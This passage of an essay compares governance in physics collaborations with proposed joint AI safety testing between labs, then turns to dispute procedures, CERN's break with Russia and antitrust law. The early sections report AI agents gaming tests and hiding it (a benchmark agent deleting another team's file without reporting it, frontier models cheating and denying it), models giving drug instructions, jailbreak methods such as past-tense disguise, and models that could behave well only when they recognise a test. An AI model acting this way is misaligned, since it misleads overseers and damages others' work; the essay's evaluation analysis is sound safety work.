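OpenAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, using 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions in the past tense. For example, they would refuse to explain how to promote racism but might describe how people had promoted it in the past. All the reasoning models resisted most attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more often.

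The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions designed to make models invent facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates in tests of scheming (pursuing a hidden goal by deception). Opus 4 did worse when it could reason first.

Anthropic looked at how models handle abuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 did best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were easier to misuse, and the help they gave included detailed instructions for making drugs.

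The two companies agreed about o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which makes those findings more credible. They seem to disagree about o4-mini, which resisted jailbreaks well in OpenAI's tests but cooperated with misuse in Anthropic's. Both results may be right, since OpenAI disguised forbidden questions and Anthropic placed models in simulated scenarios. A model could be good at spotting disguised requests and still agree too readily to open ones. Physicists would want to establish what each group had measured before calling this a conflict.

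OpenAI acknowledged that the AI system it used to grade the jailbreak answers often misread polite refusals. In one case, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked how to keep them out of his flats without saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused bluntly, but failed Opus 4, which told him to use lawful criteria such as credit history and apply them equally to everyone. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that such errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own best ones. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, so more questions would not have averaged them out.

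Some tests favored the Claude models. In one, human testers had found conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. The Claude models did very well, but nobody had searched for conversations that would work on them. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned that differences in access and familiarity made exact comparisons impossible. It also warned that deliberately difficult tests do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

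There is little sign that the two labs disparaged each other, as rivals might, since Anthropic ranked a competitor's model above its own and OpenAI explained away a result in its own favour. It is harder to rule out that they went easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. The stakes were also low because all the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had replaced its own with GPT-5 by the time the reports came out.

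The companies called the exercise a pilot, but they do not appear to have published a second round. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic has since released Petri, a free tool in which AI agents invent test situations for other models. Any lab can now run this kind of test on a rival's public model without asking permission.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments began joint tests earlier, in late 2024, when the British and American AI safety institutes together examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses joint testing by these two institutes as an example of real collaboration, as distinct from countries merely announcing shared goals.

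An international network of such institutes, formed in November 2024, has published several joint exercises. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore then led tests of two other open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Native speakers checked the AI grader's decisions, and the institutes concluded that they still needed native speakers to do this. In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cyberattacks.

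The institutes used these exercises mainly to compare methods, and did not set out to rank the models. This is sensible, because a disagreement between two laboratories about a model is useful only if they know they would get the same result from the same test.

The institutes also have an advantage over the companies, because their staff's salaries don't depend on a lab's profits. Their tests can embarrass the whole industry. In July 2026 the British institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). But one institute did that work alone, and the network has not repeated it as a group.

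### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker for which it runs the same tests on many companies' models. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models, though not every model has been tested on every benchmark. Gray Swan's researchers write the questions and keep them private. Some of the attacks used in the tests come from public contests, in which the company has paid more than $1 million in prizes.

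*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat, also known as reward hacking. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

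OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, is just outside that range, so the tracker can't reliably rank models with similar rates, though it can certainly distinguish Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7.

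These figures are consistent with the British finding that every model cheated, because a model that cheats even once in 125 attempts counts as having cheated. A headline about whether models ever cheat will sound much worse than a table of how often they do. The two organisations also used different tasks and, for the most part, probably different models.

Faisal calls the tracker independent, and Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. But Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder and chief technical adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety oversight committee. Kolter lists both positions on his website. OpenAI's models took the top four places in the cheating test.

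This is not evidence that anybody adjusted the scores. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of the tracker's tests, which measures whether outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Gray Swan also publishes its data. But because the questions are private, nobody outside can check whether the scenarios happen to suit the models whose faults Kolter knows best. A second organisation could find out by testing the models on its own private scenarios.

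### How independent the checks are

Kolter's two roles are part of a wider pattern. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a safety non-profit and then advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the safety committee that Kolter chairs. Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, so some of this movement is unavoidable. Physicists also change jobs, but those who check a rival group's results can't usually expect to receive shares by joining it.

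Testers also have financial ties to the labs. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all in unconditional donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, but more than a third of its revenue came from people whose wealth may depend on how the public sees their employers.

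The AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with the industry they assess. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) wrote that the standard's employment check misses people who recently left a lab, used to consult for one or have a job offer pending. He added that the standard cannot remove evaluators' fear of losing future access if they write a harsh report. He is right about this pressure, since METR admitted to a similar worry about its report on the Hugging Face attack. But calling the evaluations "clearly captured" goes further than this evidence supports, because METR still published findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI.

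Shared staff and money mainly affect whether a tester is willing to report bad news. Better rules can help. For example, AEF-1 could require evaluators to disclose any job offer from a lab they are testing and to wait a year before accepting one. Shared methods are a separate problem because they can mislead even honest testers.

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2% of requests, and three labs each test it with 1,000 requests. They all use the same AI grader, which misses half of the dangerous answers. Each lab will find about 1%, and their pooled result will be 1.0% with an uncertainty of about 0.2 points. The true rate is higher than this estimate by five times the uncertainty. The labs would take their agreement as confirmation, much as BICEP2's team could do when the Keck telescopes saw the same pattern.

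*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends joint, standardised testing partly because it avoids "blind spots unique to individual labs". Such testing does avoid those, but standardising everything would leave the labs with the same blind spots. ATLAS and CMS share definitions and statistical methods but keep their detectors different.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic difficulty that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could fool two labs even if they asked different questions. The 2025 exercise showed that labs can check each other's ordinary safety claims, but it gave them much less evidence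 about whether a model might try to escape control.

### What a combination group would have to standardise

An AI evaluation group modeled on the Higgs combination group would first have to define the quantity its members measure. Gray Swan reports the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt for some tests and within 15 attempts for others. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. Two labs could therefore publish 10% and 79% for the same model and both be correct.

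The labs would also have to record exactly what they tested. Opus 4's scheming score changed when it could reason, and both companies switched off some external safeguards for the exercise. The labs should therefore report the model version, reasoning setting, available tools and active safeguards with each result. OpenAI left one set of tests out of its comparison because the two companies' models handle developers' instructions differently, so the labs might need to agree on how to translate between the formats.

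Graders need calibrating, as detectors do. Human experts could judge perhaps 500 answers from each company's models, and every lab would run its own grader on the same answers. If a grader wrongly failed 8% of Claude's safe answers and 2% of GPT's, the group could correct for the difference and include the remaining doubt in the uncertainty. Testers may be able to detect cheating without human judgments. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds tempting shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one. This method catches only the use of planted shortcuts, so it would have to supplement other tests.

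Each lab would then list its sources of error under common names and mark those it shares with other labs, such as a grader, software or a public question set. Making this list might be the most useful part of the exercise. If a group found that four supposedly separate evaluations all used one grader, it would know to count them as closer to one than to four. The labs should submit their results before they see anyone else's.

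The group should leave the questions and the methods of attack to its members. This would also make it easier for governments to take part. Bucknall and colleagues found that shared protocols are among the more suitable areas for cooperation, even between geopolitical rivals, but warned that tests concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can expose secrets. Britain and Singapore, for example, could agree on how to run and score a test of biological knowledge while each kept its own questions secret.

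Finally, the group would need the authority to refuse to average conflicting results. If one lab found that a model helped would-be poisoners 2% of the time and another found 20%, publishing the 11% average would reassure some readers and alarm others for no good reason. The group should publish both numbers, as physicists did with the W boson, and have the two labs exchange a sample of their questions to find out why their results differ. Cheating by agents would be a good first subject, because Gray Swan and the British institute already measure it separately.

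## Disputes, expulsion and withdrawal

Members of large physics collaborations quarrel about money, credit and behaviour. More data cannot settle these disputes, though it usually settles disagreements between experiments about a particle. The collaborations have written procedures for handling such disputes, for expelling members and for letting them leave. Outsiders seldom see the procedures in use, but two conflicts became public: the revolt against OPERA's leaders in 2012 and CERN's break with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

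### Steps for settling a dispute

Suppose institutes from two countries have built part of an LHC detector together, the part fails, and their funding agencies disagree about who should pay for the repair. Under CERN's memorandum of understanding for running the detector, the agencies first negotiate within the collaboration. If they can't agree, they go to the Resources Review Board, where the other agencies can press for a compromise. If that fails too, the President of the CERN Council arranges arbitration, choosing a procedure if there isn't an established one.

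A dispute between a funding agency and CERN goes first to the RRB and then to CERN's standard procedures. A missed contribution goes through the same steps and "may result in specific action against the defaulter", but the MoU doesn't define that action. It does bar an agency from withholding money it owes for building the detector because of a dispute over running it. Disputes between institutes follow their collaboration's own rules.

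The MoU is not legally binding, so an agency could probably ignore the arbitrator. It would then have to face the other agencies at the next RRB meeting about six months later.

LIGO's process is shorter. Under draft procedures from 2023, the chairs of a deadlocked working group in the LIGO Scientific Collaboration must ask the head of their division for help. If that doesn't work, the collaboration's elected spokesperson discusses the matter with the management team and decides. The council, which represents all the groups, takes over only if resolving the dispute requires a change of policy. Its chair can then call a separate meeting of the main parties to draft a compromise.

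### Complaints about people

Personal grievances need more privacy. Suppose a postdoc believes the chair of her working group broke the rules by crediting her software to someone else. She can first talk to LIGO's ombudsperson, who gives confidential advice and can mediate informally, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC Ombudsperson*.

If that doesn't help, she can make a formal complaint. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC policy for formal complaints* gives her 30 days from the incident to write to the head of her group, who must answer within ten working days. She can then appeal to the heads of the working group, and after them to the spokesperson. The spokesperson can reject the appeal or form a panel of three, including a senior member of her group and one from another group. The panel's decision is final. She may skip anyone too closely involved, as the chair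 is here, and complaints about the spokesperson go to the head of the LIGO Laboratory. Neither side may bring a lawyer or record the meetings.

These rules come from the procedure's first version. LIGO is now on its third, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC Grievance Procedure*, so some details may have changed. The first version's deadlines are sensible because they stop a manager from blocking a complaint by ignoring it. If he misses one, the postdoc can go straight to the next step. But the spokesperson sits on the final panel and also chooses one of its other members, which gives one person a lot of influence over the result.

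The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA Collaboration leaves cases of discrimination and sexual harassment mainly to the institutions where they happen, since it employs almost nobody and can't discipline a university's staff. Its *Code of Conduct* (2026) calls membership "a privilege, not a right" and makes the accused person's own collaboration responsible for handling a complaint. If that collaboration can't resolve the conflict, it refers the case to the person's institution and may then act on what the institution finds. Similarly, AI companies in a joint programme couldn't punish a rival's employee but could bar them from the programme.

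### Three ways to leave LIGO

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's October 2024 bylaws allow its council to expel a person or group for "willful and/or egregious violations" of the rules. A standards and conduct committee sets the procedure and can investigate cases. Under the 2023 draft, the committee's chair, the spokesperson or the council can start the process, and the accused can send the council a written statement. Expulsion takes two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and the expelled member stops signing papers. The collaboration has since updated its expulsion policy.

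If a group does too little work, its membership expires after two failed annual reviews. The group can reapply, but it will need a new work plan and the votes of two thirds of the council. Expiry is easier on everyone than expulsion because nobody has to accuse a colleague of misconduct or campaign for votes against them. The group also gets a year's warning.

A group can leave just by writing to the spokesperson. Its authors stay on the author list for another 12 to 18 months, depending on when the group leaves, and can later ask to sign the first paper that uses an important piece of their work. In return, the group must leave behind all its code, results and documents, including unfinished ones, and its members remain bound by the confidentiality rules. LIGO makes the handover easier by requiring open-source licences for the software behind its publications. A group that promises to write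 a program hasn't met that commitment until the program has such a licence, so it can't easily take the program away when it leaves.

A funding agency that withdraws from an LHC collaboration must give the collaboration and CERN's Director-General at least 18 months' written notice, so that the Resources Review Board (RRB) can plan at least one annual budget without it. CERN then negotiates "reasonable compensation" for the collaboration, and the RRB confirms it. An institute can leave under the collaboration's own rules after telling its agency. The articles of the memorandum of understanding contain no procedure for expelling an agency, so CERN had none to use when Russia invaded Ukraine.

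### The vote on OPERA's leaders

By late March 2012, OPERA's members knew that a loose cable and a badly tuned clock explained their faster-than-light neutrino result. The collaboration board voted on whether it still had confidence in the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. Scientific American reported that the vote followed months of internal tension and leaks to the press.

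Sixteen of the 29 group leaders (55%) voted against Ereditato and Autiero, according to Gizmodo's *Two leaders of “Faster-Than-Light” Neutrino Team Resign*, which cited the journal *Science*. The motion needed two thirds, or 20 votes, so it failed by four. Ereditato reportedly resigned within minutes anyway, and Autiero followed the next day.

Luca Stanco, who led the group from Padua, told Commissariat in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* that many members thought Ereditato had failed to make clear that the result was preliminary. Stanco was "against the way things were communicated" to the press. Ereditato still maintained that it had been right to release an uncomfortable result and let others examine it.

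The two-thirds rule protects leaders from a narrow majority angry about one decision. It couldn't protect these two, because a spokesperson cannot give orders and can hardly lead when more than half the groups have voted against him. A company's chief executive could survive such a staff vote if the board still supported him. The vote did give OPERA's dissenters an orderly way to be heard, six months after they had lost the argument over publication.

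### Russian institutes on LHC papers

The quarrel over author lists was harder to settle because much of the pressure came from outside the collaborations. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western governments and funding agencies told their scientists to limit their links with Russian institutes. DESY, a German laboratory that takes part in ATLAS and CMS, banned publications with co-authors from those institutes (Van Mechelen, 2023, *Science4Peace in difficult times*). But hundreds of physicists at Russian institutes had earned authorship of the LHC papers.

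The collaborations posted new results online without author lists and held the papers back from journals. Researchers estimated that dozens of ATLAS papers were waiting, according to Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*. The delay probably hurt young physicists most, since they needed published papers for job applications.

After about a year of discussion, the boards of ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb held a common vote on three options, and "option C" won the most support. *Author list in publications* (Parsamyan and Tessarotto, 2023) gives its terms. Physicists from Russian and Belarusian institutes would sign with their names and their researcher identification numbers, if they had them. The words "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" would replace the name of the institute. A similar phrase would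 replace the name of JINR, the international laboratory near Moscow.

The experiments would not thank the Russian and Belarusian funding agencies or JINR in their papers, but would certify these bodies' contributions on request. They would also give journals the full list of institutes confidentially. CERN's managers wanted all CERN experiments to do the same, and the smaller COMPASS experiment put the proposal to its board in March 2023.

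Belle II, an experiment in Japan, removed every author's institute and country from its papers. It still thanked its funders, but noted that this did not endorse any statement by a government or institute. This treated the Russians more equally than Option C did, but it also meant that no other university was named. Option C left most institutes' credit in place and replaced the names of the Russian institutes with a phrase that readers could still tell referred to them.

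CERN's arbitration procedure would have been of little use in this dispute because it relies on the President of the CERN Council, which had already suspended Russia's observer status. A vote on three specific wordings worked better because physicists who disagreed about sanctions could still agree on what to print. The collaborations still needed a year to reach that vote.

### CERN's break with Russia

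The CERN Council (2022) declared in June 2022 that it intended to end its cooperation agreement with Russia when it expired. The agreement would have renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave at least six months' written notice. The council made the final decision in December 2023. According to CERN's *Russian Federation*, it also ended the memoranda of understanding that let Russian institutes take part in the experiments, all with effect from 30 November 2024. Everyone involved had almost a year's notice of the decision and more than two years' warning that it was likely.

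About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine, several hundred of them from JINR, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Some had signed statements against their government and could not safely go home. CERN's managers and colleagues on the experiments helped people find jobs elsewhere, giving priority to those in danger and those essential to running the machines. About 90 found positions in Europe or the United States and could stay.

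Those who returned to Russian institutes kept signing papers for a year, as anyone who leaves does. About 100 doctoral students kept their access to the data for a year to finish their theses. ATLAS and the other experiments spent the notice period teaching other institutes to do the departing groups' work. Mnich, the research director, thought they had succeeded in most cases but said "there may be exceptions where science will suffer."

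CERN and the other members also had to replace Russia's contributions, which included yearly running costs and components worth CHF 50 million for upgrading the accelerator and the experiments. The MoU provides for compensation when an agency withdraws, but CERN had ended the agreement itself, and the remaining members bore the cost. They kept what Russia had already delivered, including the brass in part of the CMS calorimeter, which came from more than a million old Soviet Navy shell casings.

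The council made an exception for JINR, whose members include countries besides Russia, and kept its agreement with the institute. However, CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that restrictions from March 2022 still apply. Physics Today reported that existing work can continue, but JINR can't start new joint projects or send new people. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, objected that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions. About 93% of JINR's employees and nearly 80% of its budget come from Russia. Hannes Jung, a CMS physicist who helped found a group opposing scientific sanctions, wanted to keep the connection for the future.

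Hryn'ova's figures make it hard to see JINR as independent of Russia. But a partial membership that freezes a partner's role has practical advantages. The experiments keep experts they need, and the two sides can rebuild the relationship later without starting over.

### Trust across 53 collaborations

These are only two conflicts, and both were unusual. *Structures of Scientific Collaboration* (2007), by Wesley Shrum, Joel Genuth and Ivan Chompalov, looks for patterns across 53 collaborations in physics and related sciences. It draws on interviews with participants and statistical comparisons of how the projects were organised, how much people trusted one another, how often they clashed and how well they thought the project had gone.

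Projects with more trust tended to have less conflict, but they were not noticeably more successful. The three sociologists concluded that formal rules reduce the need for trust. If an agreement already specifies who owns the data and who builds which component, two groups that dislike each other can still finish their parts. Scientists complained about bureaucracy, but most of their projects used it to protect the participants' independence.

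OPERA fits this finding quite well. It lost its leaders over a breakdown in trust, but its groups kept analysing data under new leaders. In 2015 the collaboration announced the discovery it was built to make, that neutrinos of one type turn into another on the way from CERN to Italy.

Shrum and his colleagues also found that particle physics collaborations relied more on consensus and less on formal hierarchy than those in other fields. This is a reason for caution about copying ATLAS's informal habits. AI labs compete for customers and lack long experience of running projects together, so they would probably need more written rules than physicists do. The study is also limited because all 53 projects predate the LHC's first collisions, and participants may remember successful projects as happier than they were.

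### A minimum agreement for AI labs

A new body such as SAFA would need at least the following four terms. The Frontier Model Forum's unpublished agreement may already contain some of them.

| Clause | Possible terms | Physics model |
|---|---|---|
| First forum | One senior safety manager from each lab in the dispute; ten working days to agree. The other members then try to settle it within a month | Negotiation within the collaboration, with LIGO's deadlines |
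| Neutral arbiter | Three outsiders whom all members choose in advance, with no shares in any lab | Arbitration through the President of the CERN Council |
| Graded sanction | Private warning, then public notice, then loss of votes and detailed test results, then expulsion | LIGO's expiry and expulsion |
| Exit | Six months' notice; the lab leaves its tests behind and deletes the others' secrets | The LHC's notice period and LIGO's duties on leaving |

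One lab might accuse another of training a model on the questions in a shared safety test after noticing that the model completes some questions word for word from only the opening. The two labs' safety managers would compare notes, and the accused lab would search its training data. If it found that a contractor had copied the questions by accident, it would report the mistake, the members would replace the questions, and the dispute would end.

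If the accused lab finds nothing and its rival doesn't believe it, somebody has to inspect the training data. No company would let a competitor do that. The arbiters could search the data on the company's own computers and report only whether it contains the questions. They would need technical skill and a duty of confidentiality. The labs should agree on the procedure before any dispute begins. CERN's President can choose a procedure when a case arises, but companies with a product at stake would argue about the choice for months. Labs can also make the ruling binding by contract, which physicists chose not to do.

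Expelling a member by a two-thirds vote is riskier in a small group. If SAFA had only its three founders, two could expel the third, which might be the competitor they would most like to weaken. The arbiters should have to confirm a serious breach before any vote. With six members, four of the other five should then have to agree. Most cases need not reach an expulsion vote if a lab automatically loses its voting rights after failing two reviews in a row, as a LIGO group loses its membership. Members should keep sending urgent security warnings even to a lab they have expelled, because its customers have done nothing wrong.

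The exit terms need the most adaptation. A LIGO physicist who leaves with a secret can do limited harm, and the secret loses its value when the paper appears. A lab that leaves after seeing the others' test questions could train its next model to pass them. It should have to delete its copies and promise not to train on them, and an outside auditor should check that it complies. The remaining members should still replace the most important questions, since the departing lab's staff will remember what they have read. The remaining members also know where the departing lab's models are weak, and they must keep that secret and not use it in their marketing.

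Eighteen months' notice would span several generations of AI models. Six months is probably enough to hand over the tests, as long as the departing lab gets no new secrets after giving notice. The departing lab should grant the others a permanent licence to use and change the tests it built. If a government orders a lab to leave, the agreement should treat its departure as a suspension rather than a breach and leave it a way to return, as CERN has done for JINR.

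### Would a lab care about losing access?

A lab that left SAFA would keep its customers, and it would have no shared machine like the ATLAS detector to lose. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that American technology companies founded to discuss responsible AI. Baidu, its only Chinese member, left in 2020 without obvious harm to its business. But the partnership mostly produced guidance that anybody could read. A body that shares private tests and security warnings has more to withhold from labs that leave.

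How much more depends on the lab's size. Suppose six labs warn one another about attacks. The largest finds 50 a year and the other five find ten each, with no overlap, so every lab learns of 100 a year.

| Who leaves | Attacks the departing lab still knows about | Attacks each remaining lab still knows about |
|---|---|---|
| A small lab | 10 | 90 |
| The largest lab | 50 | 50 |

If a small lab were expelled, it would lose 90% of its information, while the others would lose very little. The threat of expulsion should therefore work on small labs. If the largest lab were expelled, it and each of the remaining labs would lose half of their information, so the others would hesitate to carry out the threat. Real warnings overlap a good deal, so any lab would lose less by leaving. A rich lab could also replace most of the shared tests with its own within months.

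The largest labs would have more reason to stay if their customers insisted on certified models. Public notice of a breach might have some of this effect even without certificates, particularly for a company that advertises its safety record.

### If the largest member leaves

CERN could manage without Russia partly because no single component of the programme depended on it for long. Even so, the heads of the four large LHC experiments told Research Professional News in a joint statement that "there will clearly be effects" on the upgrade (*Preparation of Large Hadron Collider upgrade will be affected, say experiment heads*). SAFA would be much more vulnerable to a member leaving. If Google, OpenAI or Anthropic left, the other two would lose a large part of the staff who understood the tests, and they might wonder why they should follow rules that their strongest competitor ignored.

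The members could prepare for a company's withdrawal from the start. At least two labs, or one lab and an independent institute, should be able to run every shared test. A neutral organisation could hold copies of the tests and the software, so that a departing company couldn't switch them off. The members could also pay a year's costs in advance, which would give the remaining members time to find new ones or cut the budget.

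Members should also decide beforehand whether the safety standards still apply to those who remain after a member leaves. If the standards lapse when one large company leaves, that company can end them for everyone and can threaten to do so in every negotiation. A better rule would keep them in force for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and then let the remaining members vote on whether to change them. Some might still loosen their standards to keep up with the lab that left, but they would have to do so openly and by a vote.

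## Competition, secrecy and antitrust law

If the members of a body such as SAFA voted to keep a safety standard after a rival had left, their decision would be an agreement between competitors, which American courts treat with suspicion. If OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back their models for a year, for example, customers could sue them for three times their losses. ATLAS and CMS could agree to delay their papers for a year without a similar legal risk.

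AI companies also sell competing products, keep their designs secret and replace their models every few months. Each of these practices weakens something that physics collaborations depend on to stay together.

### Rivals without a common machine

Public agencies pay for both ATLAS and CMS, and a physicist keeps her salary even if the other experiment makes a discovery first. But an AI company that gives a competitor a better safeguard may help that competitor win a major customer. A sceptic would therefore expect the labs to share only what does not weaken their competitive position.

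In 1987 fourteen competing American chipmakers that were losing ground to Japan founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. The US government contributed roughly $100 million a year, about half of the consortium's early budget. The founders had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to show one another their best ones, so SEMATECH turned to improving the equipment that they all bought from outside suppliers.

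AI labs also depend on things that none of them competes to sell, such as secure environments for dangerous tests and tools for monitoring AI agents. Few customers choose a chatbot because its maker has a better test environment, so a lab loses little by helping rivals improve theirs. A joint programme could therefore do plenty of useful work in these areas, even though competition limits its scope.

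The chipmakers had a motive that AI labs lack, because better equipment made their own chips cheaper. Much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who aren't the labs' customers, so the labs will probably spend too little on safety if they have to pay for all of it themselves.

### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

Physicists build careers by publishing, and their competitors can use whatever they publish. A company's training methods are most valuable while no one else knows them. In the United States, they count as trade secrets only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a lab that described them to rivals without a confidentiality agreement could lose that legal protection as well as its competitive lead.

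Joint testing can reveal secrets in less obvious ways. If a lab let a rival keep 50,000 answers from an unreleased model, the rival could train its own model on them. A competitor that saw only a table of scores might still learn that a much better model was coming and change its prices or launch date.

Companies planning a merger often solve a similar problem with a "clean team". A few employees or outside advisers examine both companies' sensitive data, take no part in decisions about prices or products, and pass on only their conclusions. A clean team for AI labs could tell Anthropic that its safeguards fail against a new attack without revealing which rival's model resisted it.

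Clean teams are less useful for protecting dangerous findings. Someone with no role in sales can still leak instructions for making a pathogen, so the labs would also have to limit access according to the harm a leak could do.

### Decades against months

The LHC experiments have planned their work over decades. By contrast, METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours for public models.

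A funding agency must give 18 months' notice before it leaves an LHC collaboration. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would double five times in that period, from 27 hours of skilled work to about 860. LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA have already spent more than 18 months negotiating their merger. If a group of AI labs took two and a half years to agree on duties, the models those duties were meant to cover would no longer be in use.

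But physicists can act quickly when they have agreed on the procedure beforehand. LIGO, for example, sends alerts to astronomers within minutes. AI labs could keep the same rules on votes, fees and arbiters for years, and let a small technical panel replace tests within weeks.

Rapid progress also weakens the threat of losing future cooperation. Suppose a lab would gain $100 million by skipping a promised test and launching early, but would then lose access to the joint programme, which would cost it $10 million a quarter. The losses would equal the gain after two and a half years. That is a short time in particle physics, but managers who expected one company to dominate the market within a year would count only $40 million in losses and launch early.

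The labs could sign a contract to deposit money with a neutral body and forfeit it immediately if they break their promises. This would make the promises more credible, but the contract would also be good evidence that the labs had agreed to restrain their competition.

### How the law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification.

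*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause in AI development could fall into this second category. Courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, and a pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to defend a pause on safety grounds. An American engineers' association once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

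He applies the law to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once the developer has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A signed pact carries the most risk. It would be somewhat less risky legally for each lab to have a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. A court could still object that one company's failed test stops another company's product.

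Most safety cooperation carries much less legal risk than a pause. Felstead lists several forms in his earlier paper, including joint testing, incident sharing and common standards. The table roughly ranks these and related arrangements, though a court would look closely at the details of each.

| Cooperation | Antitrust risk | What would make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing tests and safety methods | Low | Companies of any size can use them |
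| Warning one another about attacks | Low | The warnings leave out prices, customers and launch dates |
| Joint safety research | Low to medium | Each lab stays free to do its own research |
| Common tests | Low to medium | Outsiders help to write them, and each lab decides how to act on the results |
| Certificates that big customers require | Medium | Any developer can earn one on equal terms |
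| Exchanging plans for unreleased models | Medium to high | A clean team sees the plans, not the competitors |
| Pauses ordered by a common auditor | High | The auditor applies published criteria without consulting the other labs |
| A direct agreement to delay releases | Highest | Congress passes an exemption or requires the delay |

American law already gives joint research some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to it, and partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement can limit any damages to the actual loss. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that this rarely helps AI researchers, who need to contact one another quickly and without a formal contract. This is a good objection when a lab needs to send an urgent warning, but a much weaker one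 for a lasting programme with written duties, which the labs would be setting up if they followed the physicists.

### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

The heads of two leading labs have publicly disagreed about antitrust exemptions for safety discussions. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. He wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption.

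The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He pointed out that airlines, which compete fiercely, help one another with safety.

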